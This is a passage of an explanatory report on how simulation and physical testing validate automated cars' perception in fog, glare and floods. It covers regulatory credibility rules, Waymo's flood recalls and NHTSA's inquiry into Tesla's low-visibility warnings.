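The standard error falls only slightly, from 3.8 to about 3.6 percentage points, and 17 more real scenes would have achieved the same reduction. The ten thousand simulated scenes add little precision because the simulation predicts individual verdicts poorly. If the simulator missed only one or two of the 18 failures and rarely raised a false alarm, the same method would make most of the real testing unnecessary.

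### What 235 studies measured

Few researchers have collected the data for such a table. Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 peer-reviewed studies published since 2018. In 179 of them (76 percent), researchers tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, whether or not they also measured it. Most of these researchers tried to show only that a new method does better than an old one, which is easier than showing that the remaining error is small enough to trust a verdict.

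The comparisons are also concentrated at the first two levels. Sensor signals or perception scores appear in 107 studies, safety outcomes such as collisions in 34, and pass/fail or disengagement rates in only eight. Of the 61 studies that report more than one of the four families of measures, nine report at least three, including three that report all four. Even these don't necessarily trace an error from the sensor through the car's behaviour to the verdict, and the survey couldn't determine how many do.

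A further 16 studies contain no substantive evaluation, and 15 of them propose a way to reduce the gap without testing it. Only three used a chamber that produces artificial rain, fog or spray. The survey leaves out industrial reports, so manufacturers may have better data than the literature suggests. But 80 percent of the published studies released no code, data or other material, so outsiders can rarely calculate the missing results. The town car's manufacturer will probably have to record its own 100 pairs, and record them again when the detector or the fog model changes.

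## What the results justify before deployment

After these tests, the town car's manufacturer has to decide where, how fast and in what weather the car may drive itself. How much a simulated result supports that decision depends on how well someone has checked the simulation in the same conditions.

### Acting on failures and passes

If a car misses a pedestrian in simulated fog, the manufacturer first has to find out whether the car or the simulator is at fault. Before paying for a physical test, an engineer can check whether the pedestrian is visible in the simulated image, then repeat the scene with a different fog model. If the car fails again, the manufacturer recreates the scene with a dummy in a fog chamber or on a foggy test track. A failure that recurs there justifies repairing the car or narrowing its operational design domain.

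In the invented exposure figures used earlier, fog with a visibility of 100 m or less accounts for 0.8 percent of encounters with pedestrians but half of all failures. If the car never drives itself in such fog, its overall failure rate falls from 0.22 to 0.11 percent, assuming it always recognises the fog. If it fails to recognise the fog in 15 percent of cases, the rate is 0.13 percent, so the tester has to test how reliably the car recognises such fog as well as how it drives.

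Until someone has confirmed or refuted a failure, the condition in which it appeared should stay outside the domain, because a wrong guess could kill someone, which is worse than ruling out some journeys in the meantime.

A pass in simulation is weaker evidence than it seems. It applies only to the kinds and strengths of weather simulated, on similar streets and with the same software version, and it is only as reliable as the comparison between simulated and real results. Suppose the car passes 300 foggy scenes in simulation, which puts its simulated failure rate below about 1 percent. In the previous section's hundred paired scenes, 8 of the 78 that passed in simulation failed in reality. If the 300 scenes are equally difficult, the car would fail about 10 percent of them in real fog, and with so few pairs the true figure could be as high as 19 percent.

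The manufacturer can allow for a known error with a safety margin. Suppose the simulated recognition distance is 1 m too long on average, and the error has a standard deviation of 3 m. To be 95 percent sure that the real distance in a given scene is at least 30 m, the manufacturer must require 30 + 1 + 1.645 × 3, or about 36 m, in simulation.

### The credibility assessment

Regulators want manufacturers to justify their trust in a simulator in a similar way. The New Assessment/Test Method, which the UN Economic Commission for Europe presented in 2021, combines simulation with track tests, road tests, audits and monitoring after release. Its framework for judging simulations, called a credibility assessment, covers both the models and how the manufacturer manages them, according to Siemens, which sells simulation software.

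*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) makes such an assessment mandatory in the European Union for the approval of driverless vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a predefined route, or that park themselves. The manufacturer has to show what its simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and its domain. For the town car's fog tests, the assessment would go roughly as follows.

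1. *Management.* The manufacturer documents every release of the simulator, stores each version that produced data for the approval, and links every result to its version.
2. *People.* It documents the skills and training of the team that validates the simulator and of the team that uses it.
3. *Data.* It describes the recordings with which it calibrated and validated the fog model. If the model scatters false lidar points at random, the manufacturer has to state how much the results vary and be able to repeat any run exactly.
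4. *Scope.* It states the purpose of the test, the assumptions (such as uniform fog), the limitations and the accuracy required. It also has to justify the remaining difference between simulation and reality. How much harm an error in the simulator could cause determines whether a model needs the full assessment.
5. *Verification.* It checks that the program computes the formulas correctly, estimates numerical errors such as rounding, and varies the inputs to find those that matter most. For lidar in dense fog, one of them would be the extinction coefficient.
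6. *Validation.* It compares the simulation with reality, using measures such as the detection rate or the moment when braking begins. The scenarios have to cover as much of the domain as possible. The manufacturer can validate the weather, sensor and vehicle models separately or together.
7. *Uncertainty.* It estimates the uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the model, and calculates the effect on the results. One way to assess the structure is to compare different models. For the town car, this would reveal how much the lidar fog models described earlier disagree about the points left on a pedestrian. The manufacturer then adds a safety margin where the uncertainty requires one.

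The manufacturer collects all this in a "simulation handbook". The approval authority assesses it and may carry out physical tests. The outcome defines an *envelope*, the range of uses in which the simulation counts as evidence. If the manufacturer has compared its simulated fog with real fog only down to a visibility of 100 m, a pass in simulation at 50 m should fall outside the envelope.

The credibility rules set no numerical threshold for how closely simulation must match reality. The manufacturer chooses the threshold and must justify it. This is reasonable because a parking simulator and a fog simulator need different levels of accuracy, but it leaves a good deal to the authority's expertise. Easy scenes in clear air inflate the agreement, so the authority should ask what share of the real failures the simulation missed.

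The rules also allow manufacturers to carry over results from earlier assessments. This is risky for perception tests because, as S2R-Bench showed, a comparison may no longer hold after the manufacturer retrains the detector, even if the simulator stays the same.

### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They consist of a UN Regulation, which will be numbered 185, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. The proposed technical regulation requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and road tests, present a documented argument that the system is safe, and monitor it after release, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations (*ADS*, 2026).

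An amendment proposed that month, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. This is useful for degradation tests, since an authority learns more from a stated limitation such as "radar does not respond to rain" than from a long list of passes. Draft guidance on both sets of rules also covers credibility frameworks, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules, but its advocacy director warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* against treating them as "definitive validation" of the technology.

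### How Waymo divides the work

Both the EU and the UN expect manufacturers to support simulation with physical tests. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how the company combines the two to prepare for winter.

Waymo drives on public roads partly to learn what winter conditions occur. It has driven tens of thousands of miles in snow in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. The conditions it describes range from light dustings to whiteouts and include slush, icy patches and snow piled along the road. These drives also provide training data. On closed courses, engineers create situations that would be too dangerous on public roads, such as losing grip on ice. Simulation allows testing to continue after the snow has melted and covers events too rare to wait for, such as the exceptional snowfall in New Orleans in early 2025. Once Waymo considers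 the system validated, it sets rules for when the cars may operate in local weather.

The town car's manufacturer could divide its fog tests similarly. Road drives would show which levels of visibility occur and supply recordings for checking the simulated fog. Track tests with a dummy would confirm selected failures and measure the braking distance on wet asphalt. The simulator would then vary the street, the pedestrian's clothing and the visibility thousands of times.

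Each kind of test leaves a gap that the others have to fill. Tens of thousands of miles of road testing are far too few to measure the rate of fatal crashes. A track has only a few streets, and a simulator won't produce a kind of slush that nobody has modeled.

Waymo's account contains no pass marks, failure rates or comparisons between simulated and real snow, so it describes the method without showing how well it works. The company seems to treat snow as a separate stage. It launched in Denver in September 2026 but was still testing its cars in snow in late November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

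### Tesla's late warnings

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates when reports from the road suggest a defect. Its inquiry into late or missing warnings from Tesla's Full Self-Driving began with four crashes in reduced visibility and covered nine by 18 March 2026, when NHTSA upgraded it. The conditions included sun glare, fog and airborne dust. The only person killed was a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

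NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related. Its concern extends to both the original warning system and the updated version. Tesla began developing the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash of November 2023. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had installed the update or in which vehicles.

Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, but that could mean an earlier warning with the same outcome. Even if the update had prevented all three, the other six would still have happened.

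Tesla says that drivers must stay attentive and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which cites Reuters. In a footnote on its website, Tesla likewise says that the system requires active supervision and doesn't make the car autonomous. Tesla also claimed during an earnings call in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare.

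Relying on the driver to intervene is a weak safeguard if the driver doesn't know that the system can no longer see. In its letter to Tesla of 2 July 2026, NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware of this, or of their duty to intervene. It also quotes public statements that could mislead drivers, including a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asks whether such statements match what the system can do.

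In the letter, NHTSA also asks Tesla for its relevant tests and simulations, and for the number of examples of fog, glare and dust in the data used to train and test the warning software. It requests the alarm threshold and counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A test that measures only when the system issues the alert would give the same result before and after this change, although a driver may take longer to notice a silent yellow alert.

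Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026. In the letter, NHTSA still calls the defect "alleged".

### Waymo's flooded streets

Waymo's cars have no driver to warn. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car entered a flooded section of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road in San Antonio, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). The water swept the car into a creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

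Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which the car, on faster roads, "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. The fault was therefore in responding to the flood, not in detecting it. This software could have passed a test that measured only whether the car recognised floodwater, but a closed-loop test with a deep enough flood could have exposed the fault.

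Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while its engineers worked on a permanent software fix, according to The Next Web (2026), but its cars still drove into floodwater. AccuWeather reports that on 20 May a Waymo in Atlanta drove through flooded roads several times and left its passenger, a journalist, stranded. Another stalled with water near its headlights. Waymo temporarily suspended service in six southern cities.

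On 18 November, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco, and at least five Waymo cars stopped in them, according to the mayor, cited in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced its fleet, but did not suspend the service until after 11 a.m. One passenger waited half an hour before remote operators moved the car to the right-hand lane. Some cars blocked intersections, and Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes them as "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water.

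Stopping in front of a flood is better than driving into a creek, but a test that counts only collisions would pass a car that stopped even if it was blocking an ambulance. The pass criterion should therefore specify where the car may stop as well as whether it stops.

Waymo resumed service on 19 November and suspended it again at 4 a.m. on 23 November, this time before the next storm arrived. It cited the forecast, exceptionally high tides and public safety advisories, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area ahead of stormy Thanksgiving* (2026). The company planned to resume gradually as the weather improved, but gave no date.

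### What the public record leaves open

A simulator can depict glare, fog, dust and floodwater. The Waymo World Model had generated a flooded street by February 2026, two months before the San Antonio incident. But the public record doesn't show which of these conditions Tesla or Waymo had simulated, how they had checked the simulations, or how their software had performed.

The engineers may never have put the condition on their list, or they may have simulated a version that was too mild. The simulation may also have predicted the failure correctly, and the company may have relied on the driver or on weather limits to prevent the consequences. These explanations call for a longer list, a better simulator and a more cautious decision, respectively. The cases show that cars were on public roads with weaknesses in conditions that a simulator can depict, and that Waymo's tighter weather limits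 did not keep all of its cars out of floods, but they don't prove that simulation failed.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles don't give a failure rate without the distance those vehicles drove in fog and glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage by driving mode, but mileage by weather condition would be more useful here. The number of crashes is also uncertain, because Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that, in NHTSA's view, could have led to under-reporting.

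### Releasing the car in stages

The manufacturer has to expect failures that even good tests don't reveal, but it can limit the harm by starting with few cars, low speeds and easy weather. European regulators have taken a similar approach. Since 2022, a small-series scheme has allowed at most 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which leaves the credibility rules unchanged, makes unlimited numbers possible for vehicles that park themselves, at no more than 30 km/h. At 30 km/h, the town car needs 11 m to stop on a wet road, compared with 26 m at 50 km/h.

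A small fleet limits the harm but collects evidence slowly. Suppose 20 cars driving in town each encounter 100 pedestrians a day. If 0.2 percent of these encounters happen in fog with 50 m visibility, the fleet averages four such encounters a day. To show that the failure rate in this fog is below 0.1 percent, the cars need about 3,000 encounters without a failure, which would take about two years. Because fog is seasonal, a successful first summer would not show how the cars perform in November.

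The manufacturer should therefore also approve the cars for different weather conditions in stages. It might begin with dry days, then add light rain, and allow thin fog only once its own recordings of thin fog agree with the simulation. Denser fog would remain excluded, however many kilometres the cars had driven in sunshine.

### Weather limits

A weather limit has to use a quantity that predicts the danger. Infobae reported that 58.7 mm of rain fell in the city centre on the day of the first San Francisco pause, the most for that date since 1918. That averages 2.4 mm/h over 24 hours, which BSI classes as light rain. The heaviest rain fell in the morning, but even if the day's total had fallen within eight hours, the average would have been 7.3 mm/h, just inside the town car's limit of 7.6 mm/h. Floods depend on how much water has accumulated, the slope of the street, the drains and sometimes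 the tide. The domain therefore needs a separate entry for standing water, and the operator needs flood warnings and a map of low-lying streets.

The timing of a pause matters as much as the threshold for it. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reports that Waymo paused its service there on 25 December 2025 because of a flash flood warning. In the storm of 18 November 2026, Waymo first reduced its fleet, then stopped the rest later, and some of the cars still on the road got stuck. An earlier pause would probably have prevented this, but a policy of pausing earlier would also cause more needless interruptions. The operator can measure both kinds of error by comparing past warnings with the floods that followed.

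This method works for a company that controls its own fleet. But the owners of more than three million Teslas decide when to drive, so each car has to detect the limit while driving.

### Warnings on the road

Degradation detection covers fog banks and low sun that forecasts can't locate on a particular street. The missed and needless warnings measured in simulation only predict how the system will perform in traffic, so the manufacturer has to check its performance there. The town car should record its estimate of visibility, the distance at which it first recognised each pedestrian, and the time of every warning. If the car is often within 30 m of pedestrians before it recognises them, and hasn't slowed down, the warning system isn't working, even if nobody has been hurt.

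Pressure to reduce needless warnings can lead a manufacturer to raise the alarm threshold, which also causes more missed warnings. NHTSA is asking Tesla which updates reduced false braking in poor visibility and how they affected the rates of correct and missed detections. A manufacturer should answer the same questions before each update by repeating the full set of warning tests with the new threshold.

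### Returning field failures to the test list

The EU's reporting rules formally link events on the road to the list of tests. The manufacturer must notify the authorities without delay of collisions that cause injuries or serious damage. It must also report within a month any case it has to remedy in which the car operated outside its domain or failed to reach a safe stop when it needed to. In an annual report, the manufacturer must show that the car's performance is consistent with the assessment made before its release, and include newly discovered scenarios that affect safety.

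If one of the town cars misses a pedestrian in smoke from a burning field, a condition nobody had listed, the manufacturer suspends driving in smoke, reconstructs the scene in simulation and runs the software version that was in the car. If the simulated car also misses the pedestrian, engineers can vary the smoke's density and the pedestrian's clothing to find out how far the weakness extends. If the simulated car passes, the reconstruction or the smoke model is wrong, and earlier passes with the same model are in doubt. After the repair, the car has to pass all the old tests as well as new smoke scenes that the developers didn't use for training. Smoke stays on the list of test conditions for every later version.

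This works only if the manufacturer finds the failures. In its Tesla inquiry, NHTSA counts a crash if the system was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before the crash began, even if it switched off just before impact. The town car's records should cover at least those 15 seconds and include the raw sensor data. To find pedestrians the car failed to detect but didn't hit, the manufacturer can have people label a random sample of drives in fog, rain and low sun, and compare their labels with the car's object lists.
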